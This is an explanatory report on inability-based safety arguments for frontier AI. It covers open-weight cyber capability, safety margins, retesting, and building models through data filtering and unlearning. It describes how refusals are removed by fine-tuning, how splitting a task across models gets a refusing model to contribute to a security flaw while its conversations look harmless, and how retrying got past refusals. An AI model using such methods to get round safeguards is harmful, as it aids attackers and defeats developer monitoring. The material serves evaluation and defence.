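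The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the prices of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. The open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On tasks that both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was only about 2.5 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6, which it roughly matched. Prices for cyber tasks can therefore fall very quickly, but not by a predictable amount.

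All these figures compare different models. The price of a given score falls largely because newer models reach it more cheaply, while the price of running any one model may fall much more slowly. A developer should therefore use the price of its own model in the calculation. The attacker could still switch to a cheaper model, in which case the question is whether that model is safe.

Falling prices also help evaluators. If an attacker can afford 13 times as many attempts, evaluators need 13 times as many failed attempts to support the same claim, but each one costs a thirteenth as much. Evaluators can usually afford to repeat the tests, so relying on last year's results would be a mistake.

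### Unable parts can make a capable whole

Users can also combine a model with other models. The combined system may be able to cause a harm that none of the models could cause alone, because the models may be bad at different things.

Suppose an attack has two stages. Model A succeeds at the first stage 90% of the time and at the second 5% of the time, and model B's rates are reversed. If the stages are independent, each model completes the whole attack 4.5% of the time. An attacker who uses A for the first stage and B for the second succeeds 81% of the time, even though each developer could honestly report that its own model almost always fails.

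In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) demonstrated something similar with real models. The task was to write a working program with a particular security flaw. They asked a capable model, Claude 3 Opus, for a secure program without mentioning the flaw, then asked a weaker open-weight model to add it.

| Weaker model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
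|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. Splitting the task wasn't enough by itself, since Llama 2 70B succeeded only 3.3% of the time when it did both steps. A language model graded the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors probably don't explain the jump from 3% to 43%.

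Claude 3 Opus failed because it refused, while Llama 2 70B usually failed because it wasn't good enough. The experiment undermines an inability argument about Llama 2 70B, which failed at the task on its own but could do it with help from a model that its developer didn't control. It doesn't undermine a sound inability argument about Claude 3 Opus, because refusals don't count as evidence of inability.

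Pairs of models also tended to do better when either model was stronger. So a model can become more dangerous without changing, because someone else releases a stronger model to pair with it. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

Users can also pair a language model with other kinds of software or with machines. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that combined GPT-4 with web search and laboratory robots and synthesised several chemicals. It needed GPT-4 to plan the experiments and the robots to carry them out. A specialised protein model likewise raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on Anthropic's virus-shell test.

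Several copies of one model can also work as a team. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites several cyber studies in which agents did better when they could delegate work to other agents. If evaluators tested only a single agent, their result doesn't cover a team.

Evaluators can't test every combination of models and tools, since twenty models alone make 190 pairs. They can find the steps at which their model fails and pair it with the best available model or tool for each of those steps. They should then run the same combination without their model. If the combination succeeds only when their model is included, their model has contributed to the harm, however badly it does alone.

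If the combination succeeds either way, the model may add little. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone, because several releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

### Models the developer can withdraw, and models it can't

The developer of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, can respond to these gains by retesting the model with a new scaffold, no longer offering fine-tuning, banning a user or withdrawing the model. The developer can therefore make a modest claim, such as that the model will be safe for six months, and then check again.

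With an open-weight model, the developer permanently loses these options. People can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody is watching. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the evaluators got round this by asking again a few times. The developer therefore has to consider everything people might add while the model is still useful to attackers. Attackers will probably move on to better models eventually, but the developer doesn't control when.

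Withdrawal also has limits as a protection for hosted models. It doesn't work if someone has stolen the weights, and the developer may not realize that it is needed. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3 Opus received only harmless requests for secure programs, so its developer could have read every conversation without finding out what the programs were for.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

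OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attack by a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another to solve 264 hacking challenges using a command line and a browser.

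They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in both areas:

- *Biology.* Fine-tuning raised several scores substantially, mainly because the model stopped refusing and could search the web. It beat o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point, and did worse on the others. On SecureBio's outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average.
- *Cybersecurity.* Fine-tuning barely helped, and gpt-oss stayed below o3. In simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints.

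Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next actions. None of their extra methods added more than four percentage points to the cyber scores. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. A well-funded attacker might manage that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

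OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability even after this fine-tuning. Another open model also scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI released its own model.

This was a much better test than measuring how often the released model refuses, because it used skills and money that a serious attacker might have. The biology result was fairly close, though. The fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 on outside tests, and OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. o3 was below the High threshold, but matching it is reassuring only if it was well below.

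The cyber result has a different weakness, because a better scaffold might fix some of the failures. Many of these came from giving up too early, managing time badly or misusing tools. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and acknowledge that more elaborate ones could help. Their training data also had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws.

The small cyber gains for gpt-oss and the large ones Wei and colleagues found don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and its scores allowed 12 attempts at each challenge, so the starting score already included some of the easy gains. A developer shouldn't apply either figure to its own model without checking how much work had gone into the starting point.

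### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues predicted that even small open models might reach High if AI kept improving at a similar pace. Large open models have since become far more capable at hacking. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by working backwards from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which Lee (2026) also reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*.

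That is the entire budget of the data analyst in the cyber template, so money would no longer be the obstacle. The analyst would still have to set up the model and find a way to use the attack.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

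Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what they measure:

| Source | What it compares | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | 93 days |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the third estimate, for GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the last, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and puts Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models in its July tests, so the gap may have been smaller after users had worked on them.

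None of this shows that OpenAI was wrong about gpt-oss. But its argument for gpt-oss is little evidence about the risk from open models in late 2026, because an attacker can now choose a much stronger one. When a closed model first shows a dangerous cyber ability, other developers should expect an open model to have it within months, and attackers could use that open model together with the developers' own models.

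### When to retest

Before release, a developer should save the exact model version, tasks, scaffolds and records of its tests. It should also write down what it assumed about prices, techniques and other available models, so that it can tell when an assumption stops being true. These events should then trigger a retest:

| Trigger | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The claim's end date is approaching | Repeat all the tests with current techniques |
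| Price | An attacker can afford more attempts than the tests allowed for | Recalculate the attacker's chances and collect more attempts if necessary |
| New technique | A new scaffold or training method helps similar models with related tasks | Repeat the relevant tests with it |
| New partner | Another model or tool becomes good at a step this model fails | Test the two together |
| Incident | A user seems to have got help that the claim ruled out, or someone finds a broken test | Restrict the model if necessary and investigate at once |

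The developer can use prices to choose the first date. Suppose an attacker can afford ten attempts today and the tests allowed for 100. If the price of an attempt falls by a factor of $f$ each year, the attacker can afford all 100 after

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 10}{\ln f}\ \text{months}$$

The attacker could afford all 100 attempts after about 17 months if prices fall 5-fold a year, or 11 months if they fall 13-fold. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest when AI first reaches a level of performance, at about 75-fold a year. At that rate, the attacker would need to wait only six and a half months. A developer with a new and unusually capable model should therefore plan its first retest early.

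A date alone isn't enough, because a new technique can suddenly make the results obsolete, as a better scaffold did for GPT-4 Turbo. People publish new techniques constantly, so a full retest for each would be impractical. The developer can first try a new technique on the tasks the model came closest to completing, plus a few it failed badly. If the results improve by more than an amount fixed in advance, the developer should run the full tests.

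If a user has verifiably done something with the model that the developer claimed nobody could do with it, the claim is false and no retest is needed. It remains false even if the developer can't reproduce the user's success in the laboratory. More often, the evidence from an incident will be ambiguous, and the developer will need a retest to find out whether the model helped.

Developers should also decide before release who can restrict the model during a retest and how long the retest may take. Otherwise a worrying result could go unresolved for months while people keep using the model.

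For an open-weight model, the developer has to do as much of this as possible before release, including trying techniques and partners that are likely to appear soon. The developer can still retest afterwards, and if the model proves more dangerous than expected, it can warn the people who need to defend themselves and delay its next release.

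## Setting the margin between measured ability and danger

The safety margin is the gap between a model's measured ability and the ability that would make it dangerous. A developer needs one because evaluators may underestimate what the model can do, users may improve it after release, and the next model will probably be more capable. AI developers have been choosing such margins for only a few years, but cryptographers, chemical engineers and export officials have relied on limits of capability for decades.

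### What attackers can't compute

Encryption protects a message only while nobody has the computing power to break it. Cryptographers measure this protection in bits. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. It used 56-bit keys, of which there are about 72 quadrillion. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. The government didn't fully withdraw DES until 2005.

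Standards bodies now try to retire a key length before anyone can break it. No one is known to be able to break a system with 112-bit security today, but NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024), a draft from the US standards agency, would raise the minimum security level from 112 to 128 bits at the end of 2030, according to Encryption Consulting.

The margin is easiest to see in RSA, a widely used cryptographic system that an attacker can break by factoring a large number. Researchers publicly factor challenge numbers to test what is possible, and SciTechDaily reports that they use the results to recommend key lengths. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Scientific American reported that Lu seemingly used no AI, though other accounts credit Cognition's AI agent. Sixteen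 days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, which he announced in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That means about 1,100 GPUs working at once and, at $3 per GPU-hour, would cost roughly $790,000.

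| RSA key length | Approximate security level | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 72 bits | Factored in 2020 |
| 862 bits | 74 bits | Factored on 3 September |
| 896 bits | 75 bits | Factored on 19 September |
| 1,024 bits | 80 bits | Within reach of some large organisations |
| 2,048 bits | 112 bits | Out of reach of ordinary computers |

The 74-bit figure comes from Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, and a standard formula gives similar values for the neighbouring rows. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports Weis's view that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now attack 1,024-bit keys. But going from 75 to 112 bits takes 37 doublings, so an attacker would need over 100 billion times as much computing power to factor a 2,048-bit key. If attackers' computing power doubled every year, they would need 37 years to close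 that gap.

This limit is measurable because the best attacks are public and the computing they need rises predictably with key length. It stops holding when computing gets cheaper or someone finds a better attack. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agents found a cheaper way to factor these keys. A large quantum computer could break much longer keys. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so cryptographers, like AI evaluators, know only the best performance anyone has achieved so far. But cryptographers have had decades of public attempts to learn from, and evaluators may have only a few weeks with a new model.

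An attacker can copy an encrypted file today and decrypt it in ten years, so the encryption's safety margin has to last as long as the secret matters. Similarly, the margin for an open-weight model has to last as long as the model is useful to attackers.

### What a factory doesn't have

In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant held a large quantity of flammable liquid because only a small fraction of it reacted on each pass through the reactors. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer at the British company ICI, argued that engineers should look for ways to avoid having so much dangerous material, not just add equipment to contain it. He titled a 1978 article on the subject "What you don't have, can't leak". Engineers call this approach inherent safety.

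Inherent safety is the closest industrial equivalent of an inability argument, because it still works if the alarms fail and the staff make mistakes. The limit on how much of a chemical is on site is measurable, because an inspector can check the tonnage. The EU's rules on major accidents use two tiers, which for chlorine start at 10 and 25 tonnes. The limit no longer holds when a company expands, changes its process or starts storing more, but somebody has to decide to make each of these changes.

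An evaluator can't measure a model's abilities directly. A model can also gain a dangerous ability when its developer is only trying to make it better at programming.

### What a computer is allowed to do

Export officials had a number that was just as easy to check, but it went out of date much faster. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of powerful computers according to how many millions of theoretical operations they could do per second, which officials could calculate from a machine's specifications. The limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia rose from 7,000 in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, doubling roughly every 15 months.

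The government kept raising the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999, Apple advertised that its new desktop computer was fast enough to be subject to the export limits. Buyers could also link many permitted computers together, so a limit on each machine did little to restrict their total computing power.

A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. In 2022, the United States restricted AI chips partly by how fast they exchange data with each other. Nvidia made a version for China that exchanged data more slowly, and in 2023 the government rewrote the rule.

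Officials raised the limit mostly because faster computers were already widely available, not because they had judged them harmless. AI developers can face the same pressure to raise a threshold when several models are close to it. A developer may reasonably argue that its model adds little to what is already available, but this doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

### Testing an easier version of the task

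An inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues set it out, holds only if the model keeps failing at the dangerous task throughout the deployment window. A developer can support this by testing the model on an easier version of the task. For example, evaluators could give the model hints, complete the first stage for it, or turn off some of the target's defences. A model that still fails is probably further from being dangerous than one that fails only the full task.

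Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes two tests that differ in roughly this way. ExploitGym has 898 real software flaws, and models attack them with standard protections switched off. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, with the protections on. ExploitBench also scores models on 16 steps towards full control, so evaluators can see how far a model got before it failed.

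An easier test is useful as a warning only if models pass it well before they can do the dangerous task itself. If OpenAI had used the less protected browser as an easier version of its test for GPT-6 Astra, the margin would have been only the 12 hours that Astra needed to adapt its attack. Developers can check whether an easier version provides a margin by giving both versions to a series of older models. If every model that passes the easier version also passes the harder one, there is no margin.

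### Google's alert thresholds and lower tiers

Google's early-warning evaluations estimate how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. An alert threshold is meant to show when a model might reach that level before Google's next full assessment. Google calls the distance between the threshold and the level a "safety buffer", and may test more often or move the threshold if progress is making the buffer too small.

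Google fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it checks the model after each round of post-training, using information such as its size and general benchmark scores, and may repeat some of the early-warning tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. This saves work, but a narrow gain in a dangerous skill might barely change a general benchmark score.

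When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates and prepares a response, usually safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the level, it may update the alert threshold instead. That makes sense if the old threshold was too cautious. But Google doesn't give a number for "distant", so outsiders can't tell how much of the buffer is left after each change.

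Version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, added the lower-tier thresholds, which Google calls Tracked Capability Levels. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". Another covers stealth and situational awareness. There is no lower tier for cyberattacks or manipulation.

Google applies some precautions at the lower level and stricter ones at the higher level, as with the two tiers for chlorine. The chlorine thresholds, 10 and 25 tonnes, are always 15 tonnes apart, but a model might reach both AI thresholds at once.

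One of Google's higher thresholds applies when a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development well beyond historical rates. A model meets this description only after the acceleration has happened, so Google depends on the alert threshold for any advance notice.

### How often developers test

Anthropic and OpenAI originally tied their tests to growth in effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with gains from better algorithms. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase and at least every three months, with a buffer of about sixfold. If effective compute grew fourfold between two tests, only a 1.5-fold buffer would remain for everything else. That buffer was thin, because Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

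In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Its 2026 policy relies on periodic Risk Reports, which the company published in February and August. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute doubled. The 2025 version dropped this fixed ratio and tied tests to new models and significant changes.

Whichever rule they use, developers need to know how quickly models are getting better, since six months may be a cautious interval in one year and a careless one in the next. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for a margin too.)

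### How long a margin lasts

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) reports that in the original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks.

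Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of 4 hours, and a model with a time horizon of 32 hours would be dangerous. The margin is eightfold, or three doublings:

$$3.6 \times \log_2\frac{32}{4} = 10.8\ \text{months}$$

This is the time until one of the developer's new models reaches the danger level, not until the current model does.

Suppose that users can make any model four times better after release. A model measured at 8 hours could then reach 32 hours, and the trend will reach 8 hours after one doubling, in 3.6 months. After that, the developer can no longer use this argument to show that its newest model is safe to release.

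The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Margin with no gains from users | Margin with fourfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10.8 months | 3.6 months |
| Doubling takes 7 months | 21 months | 7 months |
| The true time horizon is 2.3 times the measured one | 6.5 months | None |
| The next model is 7 months ahead of the trend | 3.8 months | None |

The third row uses a realistic error. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate, even after METR had added tasks to narrow the range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. So the measurements were weakest for tasks about as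 long as the danger level in this example.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried.

An eightfold margin also isn't equally safe everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. A margin from 4 to 32 hours could therefore provide some safety, while one from 4 to 32 minutes would provide very little.

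Another problem with the 4-hour figure is that a model can sometimes complete tasks much longer than its time horizon. METR fits a curve on which success falls gradually as tasks get longer. If the model completes 80% of tasks that take a fifth as long as its time horizon, the same curve implies that it completes about 14% of 32-hour tasks. An attacker who made five independent attempts at such a task would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once. If one success is enough to cause the harm, the model may already be dangerous, even though its measured time horizon is an eighth of the danger level. The developer has to set the danger level for the success rate the attacker needs, which may be well below half.

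The 32-hour figure is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for any serious harm. Cryptographers can measure the computation an attack needs and the strength of a key in the same unit. An AI developer has to argue that a model with a given time horizon on software tasks could carry out a given attack, and an error in that argument could be larger than the whole margin.

The trend may not apply to other skills either. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. A developer who used the 3.6-month figure for laboratory skills would probably overestimate how fast they improve, but wouldn't know by how much.

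### When a model jumps ahead of the trend

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. A developer who set a margin of three doublings would have expected it to last 24 months based on the first estimate and 14 based on the second, and both would have been too long for these models.

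Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber tests into a single index. The tests mostly measure how well models exploit known flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

In the example, a seven-month jump would leave 3.8 months of the 10.8-month margin. A 13-month jump, at the top of Epoch AI's interval, would use up the whole margin even without any gains from users. A developer could test every month and still get no warning, because the jump might happen between one model and the next. Testing the new model would detect the jump, provided the developer tested the right version. An early internal version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, but the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much better.

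Several older benchmarks also didn't show the jump, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the top of them. The difference between the two models became clear only on newer, harder benchmarks.

A score of zero doesn't show how soon another model will start succeeding. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro's zero on simulated attacks under the benchmark CyScenarioBench. About five months later, Mythos Preview, a model from a different company, succeeded in 29.2% of runs on that benchmark.

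The jump was also uneven. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws, but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding them. In May, 21 organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, which may explain much of the rise. In curl, whose code is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Developers should therefore keep a separate margin for each bottleneck ability, because a large margin in finding flaws is little help against an attacker who already has a list of them and needs a model to exploit them.

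### Working backwards to a safe score

Developers can also start from what might go wrong and calculate how low a score has to be. Suppose users can improve a model by a factor $g$, the true time horizon may be $e$ times the measured one, the next full assessment is $t$ months away, and a new model may be $j$ months ahead of the trend. If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, the danger level has to exceed the measured one by a factor of at least

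$$g \times e \times 2^{(t+j)/d}$$

With fourfold gains, a measurement error of 2.3, six months between assessments, a seven-month jump and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the margin is a factor of about 112. If a time horizon of 32 hours is dangerous, the current model's time horizon has to be below 17 minutes. Assessing monthly instead of every six months raises this limit only to about 45 minutes, because the other allowances remain.

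A factor of 112 is stricter than necessary if everything is unlikely to go wrong at once, and a developer could reasonably accept a smaller factor for a less severe harm. Even so, it is only about seven doublings, compared with the 37 doublings that protect a 2,048-bit key. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models already reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. A developer with a 27-hour model would be less than a month from a danger level of 32 hours, even before allowing for users, errors or jumps.

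## Building a model that lacks the dangerous ability

Developers usually train a model and then test whether it lacks a dangerous ability. They can also try to build a model without the ability, either by keeping it from learning the dangerous material or by removing that knowledge afterwards.

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can bring it out. A model built to lack a dangerous ability has to still lack it after the same fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's paper on its own experiment, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb and so is unlikely to help a bomber even if it never refuses.

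### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to remove hazardous text from the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted models that would do badly on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge close to what a biological weapon would require.

Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the hazardous topics. A simple text search then passed any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of them.
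2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which to remove.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the text search had flagged, which was 8.4% of those in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

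The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension didn't noticeably suffer. But the unfiltered model wasn't very knowledgeable either, because O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so they removed the questions that were easy to guess before comparing the models.

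They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over roughly 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of their hazardous knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit-breaking.

This is impressive for a safeguard on an open-weight model, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $140 at $4 per GPU-hour. It used one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The data analyst with $1,000 could afford seven times as much training, and a well-funded team could afford thousands of times as much. The experiment doesn't show how much the models would improve with that much training.

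O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biothreats. This often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the invented documents contained enough biology to help them guess.

#### Anthropic's filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did a similar experiment at Anthropic with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, they describe this as a reduction of a third:

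$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} \approx 33\%$$

So the model kept two thirds of what it knew beyond guessing, which is far from inability. The filter was selective, though, since the model did about as well as before on general knowledge, science, code and prose.

The most accurate classifier Chen and colleagues tried on test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. The model they trained on the filtered data was slightly better at the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A developer therefore can't cite a classifier's accuracy as evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and has to train the model and test it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back.

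#### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering could suppress medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less loss of other abilities. The filtered models could still learn to respond appropriately to medical requests, so filtering doesn't rule out refusal training as a second safeguard.

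Filtering also became more effective as models grew. At the largest size, a filtered model would need roughly 7,000 times as much training as an unfiltered one to become as good at medical text. An attacker might need far less training, because fine-tuning on medical text teaches a model medicine much faster than continuing to train it on filtered data.

### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering is no help with a model that already exists. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, typically like this:

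1. Collect a *forget set* of material the model should lose and a *retain set* of material it should keep.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model gets worse at the forget set, or answers that it doesn't know.
3. Train on the retain set as well, to limit the damage to general ability.
4. Ask questions about both sets to check the result.

*K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, also describes methods that leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's inputs, internal activity or outputs while it runs. These methods can't support an inability argument, because anyone with the weights can run the model without them.

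The final check in the list can't distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that merely fails to produce it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that can. Suppose a model has been trained to forget 1,000 unrelated facts. An attacker fine-tunes it on 800 of them and asks about the other 200. Nobody could guess the 200 from the 800, so if the model now answers correctly, those facts must still have been in its weights.

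When Deeb and Roger ran this test on existing unlearning methods, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. A model that scored 80% before unlearning would return to about 70%. Unlearning of this kind produces something like a password-locked model, which keeps the ability but fails tests for it.

They also warn about demonstrations in which researchers fine-tune a model on new facts and then remove those facts. These may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining, where a model would have learned most of its biology.

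#### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a partial answer in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first confirmed the problem in an idealised case, where they trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never seen the material. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back. But when they trained a new model with random weights to imitate an unlearned one, it learned the wanted abilities and not the unwanted ones. The new model copies only what the old one does, so nothing in its training teaches it knowledge that the old one never shows.

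Training a new model this way takes a lot of compute, so they also tried adding noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and training the damaged copy to imitate the original. This also made removal more robust, including on the WMDP questions. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones, and they could make the large model unlearn dangerous material first with little extra compute.

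O'Brien and colleagues point out that the distillation experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. That is a much easier test than the one they ran on their own filtered models.

### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Filtering and unlearning each produce one model with one set of abilities, but a vaccine researcher may need the same virology that a developer wants to keep from attackers. A third approach lets the model learn the material but confines what it learns to a part of the network that the developer can delete.

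*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to build a model without a dangerous ability. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers directed what it learned from 20 virology-related words into a small part of its first eight layers, then deleted that part. Even after they retrained the model on virology text, its prediction error had risen nearly six times as much on hazardous biology as on general web text. However, the method wasted a lot of training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes an improved version, found that a model trained with the original method was only about as good as a weakly filtered model 20% of the way through training.

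Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, have since scaled up the idea in a method they call GRAM. It works in four steps:

1. Add a small extra module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject.
2. On general text, train the shared weights as usual. Sometimes switch on a random module too, so that the shared weights work with or without it.
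3. On virology text, switch on the virology module and always let it learn. Let the shared weights learn from only some of this text.
4. After training, delete or switch off the modules that a given user shouldn't have.

The output of each layer is then

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_{\text{core}}$ is the shared part, $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

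Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and it barely affected general performance. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the difference between having a module and lacking it grew with model size.

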